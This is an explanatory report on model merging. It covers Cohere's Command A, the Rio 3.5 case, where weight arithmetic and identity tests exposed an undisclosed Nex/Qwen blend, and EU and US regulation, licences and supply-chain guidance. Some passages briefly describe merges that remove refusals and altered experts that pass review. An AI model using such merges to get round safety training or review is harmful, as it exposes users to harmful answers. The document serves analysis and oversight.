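Cohere's 2025 technical report on Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model built for business use, gives an unusually full account of merging inside one company. Separate teams started from the same instruction-tuned model and trained experts in areas such as coding, mathematics and safety, which Cohere then merged. Starting from the merged model, Cohere trained another set of experts with reinforcement learning and merged those too. It then trained the result further on preferences between answers.

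Cohere merged models between rounds of training, so Command A as a whole was not training-free. Merging let Cohere divide the work, so the coding team could change its data without waiting for the mathematics team, and a weak expert could be replaced without retraining the others. Cohere also had most of the advantages identified in the controlled tests: a shared starting model that already followed instructions, known training data, and control over how long each expert trained. Command A is good evidence that merging can help produce a strong commercial model, but much weaker evidence of what happens when a firm merges three models it found online.

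### A layer-stacked model from April 2026

Hobbyists and small developers usually merge models that other people trained. In April 2026, for example, Kyle Hessling, an independent engineer, released an 18-billion-parameter model that attracted attention. According to Shah (2026), in *Frankenstein AI outperforms rival models*, he stacked 64 layers from two fine-tuned models by another developer. One of these imitated the reasoning style of Anthropic's Claude Opus, and the other was trained on data produced with GLM, a Chinese model family. The merged model needed only about 9 GB of memory and reportedly beat a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba across 40 capability tests.

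The stacked model tended to write garbled code, so Hessling fine-tuned it to fix this. Even then, it spent forty minutes reasoning about a request to program the game Snake and reached its token limit without producing working code. Shah blames the stacked layers for the loop, which is plausible, but the article gives no results for the two source models on the same request, and ordinary reasoning models sometimes loop as well. The win over Alibaba's model is also weak evidence, because with only 40 tests, one more pass or failure would move the score by 2.5 percentage points.

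### The release of Rio 3.5

A more serious case followed in June. IplanRio, the municipal IT company of Rio de Janeiro, published Rio 3.5 Open 397B on Hugging Face as an open model that anyone could download. Exame's *Prefeitura do Rio lança IA própria e supera modelos abertos* (2026) describes 97 weight files with a total size of about 807 GB. The model has 397 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, because its layers contain many small sub-networks and each token passes through a few of them. (Developers call these sub-networks experts too, but they are parts of one model and have nothing to do with the experts in a merge.)

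In Rio's model card on Hugging Face, IplanRio described the model as "post-trained from Qwen 3.5 397B", meaning that it took an open, already pretrained model from Alibaba and trained it further. A member of the project gave scores on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems: 80.9 for Qwen, 84.5 after the additional training, and 89.5 with SwiReasoning, a technique that changes how the model reasons before it answers. Exame cautioned that nobody outside the project had confirmed its results.

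On 14 June, the day that article appeared, 00INDEX, a developer writing on behalf of the Chinese laboratory Nex-AGI, disputed this account on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *Rio-3.5-Open-397B ≈ 0.6 x Nex-N2_pro + 0.4 x Qwen* claimed that Rio's weights were a direct blend of Qwen and Nex-AGI's own Nex-N2-Pro, and showed no sign of training by IplanRio.

The complaint was not quite fair in saying that IplanRio had presented Rio as an original model. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), a programmer's detailed blog post, points out that the model card had named Qwen as the base almost from the beginning, but the card had not named Nex.

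### Rio without its system prompt

Rio came with a system prompt that included the words "You are Rio". Nex-AGI removed the prompt and asked the model 120 questions about its identity. It answered "Nex" 95 times and never answered "Rio". In 88 answers it also named Nex-AGI, and according to 00INDEX it recited the laboratory's account of its history word for word.

These answers suggest a merge but do not prove one by themselves. Language models sometimes give another model's name because they learned from text that model wrote. If IplanRio had fine-tuned Qwen on Nex's answers, the result might also have called itself Nex. The complete absence of "Rio" is weaker evidence than it seems, since a developer can train a model extensively and still give its name only in the system prompt.

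The test shows how a system prompt can hide inherited behaviour. With its standard prompt, the model identified itself as Rio, although its weights still carried Nex's identity. A wrong name is harmless in itself, but a prompt could hide a tendency to give bad medical advice in the same way, so it is important to run safety tests without the prompt.

### Estimating a blend from the weights

The weights provide better evidence. Take one tensor, meaning one matrix or other block of weights, and write Q for its values in Qwen, N for its values in Nex and R for its values in Rio. If Rio is a blend with a share a of Nex, then

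R = aN + (1 − a)Q, which rearranges to R − Q = a(N − Q).

According to Nex-AGI's *Nex-N2-Pro* model card, Nex was built on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, so N − Q is Nex's task vector. The alleged recipe is therefore task arithmetic with a single expert and a merging coefficient of about 0.6. It adds a scaled-down version of Nex's fine-tuning to Qwen, without combining separate skills.

The value of a that fits a tensor best, in the sense of leaving the smallest squared error, is

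a = (R − Q) · (N − Q) / |N − Q|²,

where the bars give a vector's length. Whatever the blend fails to explain is the residual:

e = (R − Q) − a(N − Q).

The toy model from earlier can stand in for a tensor. Let Q be (1, 1, 1, 1) and N be (1.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1), so that N − Q is (0.6, −0.1, 0.2, 0). A blend of 60% N and 40% Q has the weights (1.36, 0.94, 1.12, 1). The formula gives a = 0.246/0.41 = 0.6, and the residual is zero.

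Suppose the developer then trains this blend further, which adds 0.05 to the second weight and 0.1 to the fourth. The estimate of a falls slightly, to 0.588, but the residual rises to 28% of the length of R − Q. Most of the residual comes from the fourth weight, which is the same in Q and N, so no blend of the two could have changed it.

In a real network, further training would change some layers more than others, so a would vary from tensor to tensor. It would also increase the residual, because most of the change would lie outside the single direction N − Q. A nearly constant a with a very small residual therefore suggests that the weights were merged by arithmetic and not trained afterwards.

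AkitaOnRails gives the values Nex-AGI reported for different parts of the network, including the cosine c between R − Q and N − Q. The length of the residual divided by the length of R − Q is √(1 − c²).

| Part of the network | Estimated share of Nex, a | Cosine | Residual, as a share of the length of R − Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-networks that tokens are routed to | 0.571 | 0.993 | 12% |
| Output layer | 0.574 | 0.991 | 13% |
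| Attention | 0.585 | 0.986 | 17% |
| Linear-attention projections | 0.586 | 0.984 | 18% |

Coincidence cannot explain cosines this high. Two unrelated changes to a tensor with 4 million weights would typically have a cosine of around 0.0005. A cosine of 0.99 is about 2,000 times as large, which is presumably what 00INDEX means by "thousands of standard deviations". But two teams that fine-tune the same model on similar data may also change its weights in similar directions. Testing the same formula on other fine-tuned versions of Qwen is therefore more useful, and 00INDEX says that they do not fit it.

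The residuals of 12% to 18% are harder to interpret because they are not tiny. Rounding may account for them. Rio's files take up 807 GB for 397 billion weights, or about two bytes per weight, which is consistent with the 16-bit format that most language models use. That format rounds each weight to eight significant binary digits, with a typical error of about 0.15%. If Rio's weights differed from Qwen's by 1%, rounding alone would leave a residual of about 15% of that difference. The actual difference depends on the length of Nex's task vector, which AkitaOnRails does not give.

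A residual of this size is also consistent with a light round of training, especially reinforcement learning, which tends to change the weights little. The estimates of a vary slightly, and the gap between 0.571 and 0.586 is about nine times the spread that Nex-AGI reported among the routed sub-networks. Rounding, slightly different merge coefficients for different parts, or a little training could each have caused this gap.

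Anyone with all three sets of weights can run a sharper test by computing the blend, rounding it to 16 bits and counting how many weights match Rio's exactly. If Rio had no further training after the merge, almost all should match once the coefficient is right. The pattern of any remaining differences would also help, since rounding errors look like noise, while fine-tuning usually leaves a few strong directions that singular value decomposition can detect.

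The formula also does not show who copied whom. If R − Q equals 0.58(N − Q), then N − Q equals 1.7(R − Q), so Nex could in principle be an exaggerated version of Rio. This is very unlikely, since Rio called itself Nex when asked about its identity.

AkitaOnRails did not repeat the weight analysis, which came from a laboratory with an obvious interest in the outcome. But IplanRio had conceded the main point by then.

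### The apology and the missing model

According to AkitaOnRails, IplanRio rewrote its model card about an hour after the accusation. The new card for *Rio-3.5-Open-397B* describes a merge of Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen3.5 followed by on-policy distillation from a stronger model. In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own answers and learns to bring its predictions for them closer to the stronger model's. The card says that IplanRio uploaded the merged model by mistake instead of the distilled one, and adds, "We are sorry for the confusion and apologize profusely."

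IplanRio repeated this explanation to a Brazilian technology site. *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* (Gonçalves, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it chose merging because the method was efficient and needed little computing power, and that it had planned to distil the merged model afterwards. The company blamed an operational failure for the release of test files.

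The cost argument holds for the merge itself, because blending takes negligible computation even for models this large. But the merge was cheap for Rio only because Nex-AGI had already paid for the training that improved on Qwen.

A wrong upload would explain why the published weights showed no training by IplanRio, but not why the first model card left out Nex, because the model IplanRio says it meant to publish also started from the merge. Gonçalves reports that the company attributed the missing credit to human error.

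It is also unclear which model produced the launch scores. If IplanRio measured the files it published, the rise from 80.9 to 84.5 on the olympiad problems came from Nex's training rather than IplanRio's. If it measured the distilled model, the scores belong to a model that nobody outside the company had seen, and people who downloaded Rio got a different one.

Publishing the distilled model would have largely settled the matter, because the same calculation could then have shown whether it contained a substantial change not explained by either Nex or Qwen. After the complaint, IplanRio removed many of the original weight files. On 20 June, the prefeitura-rio model card still promised the correct version "as soon as possible", and its corrected history did not name the stronger model used as the teacher.

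A later opinion piece, Brasil 247's *O Algoritmo da Ilusão*, says the project's defenders claimed that the files from the real training had been lost beyond recovery. This would be important if true, but the article is a poor source. It attributes the discovery to a different Chinese company, 01.AI, and names that company's Yi-34B as one of the merged models, but a model with 34 billion parameters cannot be averaged weight by weight into one with 397 billion.

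### How the blend performed

The original model card compared Rio with Qwen, and AkitaOnRails found the results mixed. Rio scored 88.0 to Qwen's 87.8 on MMLU-Pro, tied on a test of tool use, and scored 81.6 to Qwen's 84.7 on questions about videos. AkitaOnRails chose these results to show that Rio did not beat Qwen on every test, so they understate Rio's average gain.

The more important comparison is with Nex, since anyone who could run Rio could have run Nex instead. On AkitaOnRails' own programming test, which consists of one web-development task, Nex scored 83 out of 100 and Qwen 42, so merging the two may well have produced a model worse at programming than Nex. However, AkitaOnRails did not run Rio on the test, and merged models sometimes beat both of their parents.

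At least one user, the developer tarruda, preferred the blend. In *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, tarruda published a compressed version for home computers and called it a favourite local coding assistant. In tarruda's experience, Rio reasoned more briefly than Nex with similar results and did not get stuck in loops. This would make sense if including a smaller share of Nex's training weakened some of Nex's habits more than its skills. As tarruda says, this is one person's impression, and it is based on a version with about 2.5 bits per weight instead of 16.

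None of these accounts reports a dangerous answer from Rio or describes a safety test. Nex-AGI lists the source of its smaller model with the suffix "Base" but lists Qwen3.5-397B-A17B without it, which suggests that Alibaba had already trained the larger model to follow instructions. If so, any safety training in Qwen would have stayed in the blend in full, though Nex's training could still have weakened its effect.

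The intended uses of the Rio models made proper testing worthwhile. When IplanRio presented the previous generation in April, the uses under discussion included checking security-camera footage for suspicious activity and answering residents' questions, according to press coverage that AkitaOnRails cites. Mathematics and coding scores don't measure how often a model wrongly flags a passer-by.

### Copies, and the problem of counting merges

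Copies of the model page kept the old description after the original was corrected. On 21 June, The-JDdev's copy, titled *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, still described Rio as IplanRio's own development, post-trained from Qwen. A week later, so did Manusagents' copy, which had the same title. A firm that found one of these copies first would have had no reason to look for Nex. If it then used the model in its own merge, its records would have been wrong even if it had kept them carefully.

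Tarruda handled this better. The compressed version's page credits both Nex and Qwen, although its base-model entry lists only Qwen. Tarruda also replaced Rio's chat template, the file that formats conversations for the model, because it contained misleading information about the training.

Hugging Face lets developers declare which model theirs came from and whether it is a fine-tuned version, an adapter, a merge or a compressed copy. Counting the declared merges gives at best a lower bound on the number of merged models. Rio's first card, for example, listed Qwen as its base and described post-training, so a count based on such cards would have recorded Rio as an ordinary fine-tuned model rather than a merge.

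Researchers could get a better estimate from the weights by drawing a random sample of models that share a base and comparing each one's task vector with those of other public models from the same base. They would not need to test every combination, because task vectors from different experts are usually close to perpendicular, so each ingredient can be detected separately. If a merge averages four perpendicular task vectors of equal length, the cosine between its task vector and each ingredient's is 0.5, hundreds of times the value expected by chance in a large tensor.

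The comparison also still works after a good deal of later processing. If DARE drops 90% of an expert's changes and rescales the rest, the cosine with the original task vector is still about 0.32. If a developer trains a blend until the new changes are as long as the blended ones and perpendicular to them, the cosine between the total changes and the blended ones is about 0.71. The comparison would probably also have shown that the distilled version of Rio drew on Nex.

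Such a survey would miss merges whose source models were never public. It could also miss a merge whose developer had deliberately reordered the hidden units in each layer, unless researchers realigned them first.

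## Who is responsible for a merged model

Responsibility for a merged model can be unclear even when its components are known, because it may combine a base model from a large company with fine-tuned models from five unrelated developers, and its publisher may not have trained any of them. The European Union's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider", the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider can be a public body and can be based outside the EU. Uploading a model to a public repository can count as putting it on the market, in which case the provider is the developer who uploads it, not the site that hosts the files.

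### The EU's one-third test

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. (Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, dates such guidelines to 18 July 2026, probably by mistake, since the Commission's document carries the date 18 July 2025.) The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is

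training compute of the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model.

A two-model blend like Rio 3.5 takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or about 1.2 × 10¹² operations for 397 billion weights. The six-operations rule gives roughly 10²⁴ operations for training a model with 17 billion active weights on 10 trillion tokens. If training the original model took that many, the threshold would be one third of the total, or 3.3 × 10²³ operations, about 280 billion times as many as the blend takes. Testing 20 coefficients on a million tokens each would add about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, still only about 1/500,000 of the threshold.

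A developer who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is a model with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most advanced models) and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, had earlier proposed a much lower threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ for ordinary models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Merging uses far less compute than any of these thresholds.

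Guidance differs on how much the one-third compute threshold matters. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, calls the threshold a rule of thumb and says the core test is whether the change to the model is significant. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. The two versions give the same answer for most fine-tuning. They could give different answers for a merge that adds strong coding skills to a chat model and removes its refusals, which may be a significant change but takes almost no compute. Developers who rely on the threshold are probably safe in ordinary cases, but neither text is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

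The rules also differ for a company that merges its own models. The European Commission lists merging among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. It therefore treats everything a provider does to its model after the main pretraining run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. On this view, Cohere would not have created a new model by merging its own experts, and it would remain responsible for the result. If someone outside the company merged published weights in the same way, the one-third test would apply.

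### Whether the experts' training counts

For ordinary models, the guidelines count the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, they count cumulative compute, and they explicitly require this total to include the compute used to train the weights that were merged.

It is less clear whether the experts' training counts towards the one-third test for an ordinary model. The person who merges them does no training, but the merged weights include the experts' updates. For the firm with five experts, the answer makes no difference. If its 8-billion-parameter base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Training the five experts took 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, 5,000 times less than the threshold.

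With larger models, the two ways of counting can produce an odd result. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a base model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and five developers each spent another 5 × 10²³ on an expert.

| | Training operations | Above the relevant threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert, including the base model | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | No, below 10²⁵ |
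| Merged model, counting the base model once | 1.15 × 10²⁵ | Yes, above 10²⁵ |
| All five experts' training, as a modification of the base model | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | No, below 3 × 10²⁴ |

Read literally, the rules would presume that the merged model has systemic risk, but the one-third test would not make anyone its provider. The Commission could still identify a provider based on significant change instead of compute, but the guidelines do not address this case. They also do not specify whether the experts' shared pretraining counts once or once per expert. Counting it once makes more sense because the work happened only once. Otherwise, a merge of five lightly fine-tuned copies of a model that took 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations to train would also exceed the systemic-risk threshold.

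### Duties that would apply to a merge

Becoming a provider would also add only limited duties. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. For someone who modifies an existing model, the European Commission limits these duties to the modification. A merge made without training uses little or no new training data, so the copyright policy and the summary would have almost nothing to cover.

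A developer who releases the merge under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and information on its use, is also exempt from the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. Only providers of models with systemic risk have a general duty to evaluate their models for such risks and reduce them. Lowering the compute threshold would therefore make the Act apply to many more people who merge models, without requiring most of them to run a safety test.

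The open-source exemption also limits what the firm can find out about the models it downloads. The developer of an open base model must still publish a training summary and, to qualify for the exemption, describe the model's capabilities and limitations. The people who fine-tuned the experts are usually not providers, so the Act's model rules give the firm no right to documentation from them. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests using contracts to divide responsibility between the original provider and the modifier. This can work when a firm licenses an expert from a known company, but not when it downloads one from an anonymous account.

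Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a merged model may still fall under the Act if a company keeps it in-house. The guidelines treat a model as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Later that month, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some concerned safety and reportedly went to developers of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries. Neither category is specific to people who merge models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations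 for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office prefers informal discussions and expects to use its formal powers when those fail.

### Merged models in high-risk systems

The firm has further duties, regardless of compute, if it builds the merged model into a high-risk system. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 base the classification on what the provider intends the system to do. High-risk uses include those in employment, education and access to essential services. A system that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk whether its model came from a merge or a full training run. Human review of the output does not change this. Running three experts side by side would not change it either, because the draft treats connected systems with a combined purpose as one system.

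Whoever builds such a system and sells it or puts it into service is its provider, even if someone else is the provider of the model. The system's provider has to manage its risks, test it, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. A company that only uses the system is its deployer and must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. A deployer that substantially modifies the system can become its provider. This could happen if a bank replaced the model in a credit-scoring system with its own merge.

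The technical documentation has to explain which pretrained models from other developers the provider used and how it changed them, including the merge recipe. Where relevant, it also has to describe the training data, which the provider may be unable to do for a downloaded expert. That gap could be a reason not to use the expert in a high-risk system, even if the merged model passes every test.

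These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. The rules will cover systems already in service on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. Adding a sixth expert to the merge might be such a change, particularly if it gives the system a new function.

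The general-purpose model guidelines do not cover liability for harm. Hacker and Holweg examine it together with the AI Act in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. Under the EU's new product liability directive, software counts as a product from 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. The directive has no compute threshold, so a firm that merges models for a commercial product may be liable for defects even though it is not the model's provider under the AI Act. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, which protects most hobbyists but not a firm that builds their models into its product.

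### Coverage under US state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes fine-tuning and other material modifications, but the developer must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power itself. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

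Someone who only merges open models falls far below the law's threshold. Even if the firm counted the pretraining of its 8-billion-parameter base model as its own, the total would be less than 1/100 of the threshold. A frontier company that merges versions of its own model remains covered because it trained that model. A large retailer that merges downloaded models would also fall outside the law, because high revenue alone is not enough for the law to apply.

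New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses much the same compute and revenue thresholds after amendments in 2026. Illinois, or any other state that defines covered developers by their own training compute, would leave out the same people. Other laws still apply to what they do with the model. A company that uses a merged model to reject job applicants can break anti-discrimination laws no matter how cheaply it made the model.

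### How licences combine

The licence of every model in the merge matters, including the base model's, because each fine-tuned model is a modified copy of the base. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, so some licences may bind only as contracts, if at all. A firm that wants to avoid a dispute should assume the licences are enforceable. It can then use the merged model only in ways that every licence permits, and must meet all of their conditions.

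| Term in one ingredient's licence | Effect on the merged model | Compatible with the AI Act's open-source exemption? |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution, as in MIT and Apache 2.0 | Whoever distributes the weights keeps the copyright notices and the licence text. Apache 2.0 also requires a statement of changes. | Yes |
| Share-alike, as in CC BY-SA | Whoever publishes the merged model uses the same or a compatible licence. | Yes |
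| Non-commercial, as in CC BY-NC | The firm cannot use the merged model in its business. | No |
| User limit, as in Llama 3.1 | Companies that had over 700 million monthly users when the model came out need separate permission from Meta. | No |

The last column applies the criteria in the guidelines. The European Commission accepts attribution and share-alike terms, as well as proportionate restrictions meant to prevent serious harm. It rejects limits on commercial use or on the number of users. One expert model with a non-commercial licence can therefore prevent the merge from qualifying for the exemption, however small its merging coefficient.

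Some licences cannot be combined in a published merge. CC BY-SA requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to allow commercial use, while CC BY-NC-SA requires them to forbid it, so no licence for the merged model can satisfy both. The firm would have to leave one expert out or ask its developer for different terms.

Whoever distributes the merged weights is usually responsible for keeping the notices. If the firm only runs the model on its own servers, the notice conditions in MIT and Apache 2.0 generally do not apply because customers do not receive a copy of the model. Llama 3.1's stricter licence says that a product or service containing the model must carry the notice "Built with Llama", and that the name of any published model made from it must begin with "Llama".

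These conditions still apply when a model is uploaded under the wrong licence. If someone fine-tunes a Llama model and uploads it under an MIT licence, Meta's terms still cover the part that came from Meta. The firm therefore has to trace each expert back to its base model instead of relying on the licence named on the expert's page.

### What OWASP and Hugging Face ask for

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, treats merging as a supply-chain risk. It warns in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* that attackers can exploit merging to "bypass reviews". They may also introduce vulnerabilities through shared online services that merge models or convert them between formats. Reviews can fail in this way because a deliberately altered expert may pass its own safety test.

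According to SC Media, a security news site, OWASP recommends signing files cryptographically, checking their hashes (short codes that change if a file changes) and verifying the publisher. These measures help against tampering and impostors. They would not have exposed the Rio merge, because the files did come from IplanRio and a correct hash would have confirmed only that nobody had altered them since. OWASP's guidance is voluntary, though a customer can make it binding through a contract. SC Media notes that organisations are not required to track or verify adapters that they swap or merge.

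Developers can declare a merge in a model's Hugging Face metadata, where they can list several base models and name the licence. The site uses these entries to link the merged model to its parents, but they do not record the merging coefficients or the exact version of each parent. MergeKit, a common merging tool, writes the merge recipe to a separate file, which the developer can publish or delete.

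A developer can upload a model without this information, and Hugging Face does not check a declared parent against the weights. Corrections also reach people slowly. By 20 June, the corrected card named both of Rio's parents, and prefeitura-rio showed 190,694 downloads in the preceding month. Some of these may have been repeated or automatic, but anyone who had saved the model before the correction would have had to return to the page to learn what it contained.

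### Compute thresholds and their alternatives

Compute thresholds are easy to apply before anyone has tested a model. They also avoid imposing the same paperwork on a student who merges two models in an afternoon and a company that spends months on training. The European Commission argues that its high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burdens. A threshold set relative to the original model also treats small and large models alike, since training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model.

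This reasoning works poorly for merging. The guidelines justify the relative threshold by saying that modifications typically involve training on more data, which merging does not. They also state that a modification above the threshold is expected to change a model significantly, but smaller modifications may do so too. Ma and colleagues roughly tripled a Qwen model's harmful-response rate by merging in an uncensored expert, and the merge took only about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations.

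Fine-tuning can also remove refusals with little computation, so this weakness of compute thresholds is not unique to merging. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the thresholds as relatively high. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability and leaves open the use of benchmarks in future. A compute threshold low enough to cover merging would also cover ordinary fine-tuning, which uses far more compute, so regulators who want to cover merging need a criterion other than compute.

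One possibility is to require anyone who publishes a merged model to disclose how it was made. A useful record would give the exact version of every parent model, the merging method, the coefficients, any random seed, the data used to choose the settings, and the licences. Recording this takes minutes if the developer does it at the time of the merge. Users could then trace a fault to a particular parent and find other models that contain that parent.

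Outsiders could also check the record, which is rarely possible with a summary of training data. If all the parents are public, anyone with a computer that has enough memory can repeat the merge and compare the weights. This doesn't work if a parent is private or if the developer trained the model further without publishing that step. Commercial developers may object that a full recipe lets a competitor copy their product almost for free. They could give the recipe to customers or regulators in confidence, but then the public couldn't check it.

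Disclosure does not establish that a merged model is safe, because two well-documented expert models can still combine badly. Requiring developers to test the merged model when they release it would address its behaviour directly. The tests need only modest computing power, but few hobbyists would spend weeks reviewing answers from a model they give away. If regulators required only a short automatic test, developers could tune their merges to pass it and still miss medical errors or rare broken answers.

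It may be more practical to make whoever offers the merged model to users responsible for testing it. A firm that does so knows which questions its customers ask and how much harm a wrong answer could do, whereas the person who uploaded the merge may know neither. The EU's rules for high-risk systems already work roughly this way, but they leave out most customer-service systems. Firms would repeat some of each other's tests, although they could share results for identical weights and settings. This approach would do little about someone who downloads an uncensored merge to misuse it, since that person has no reason to test for refusals.
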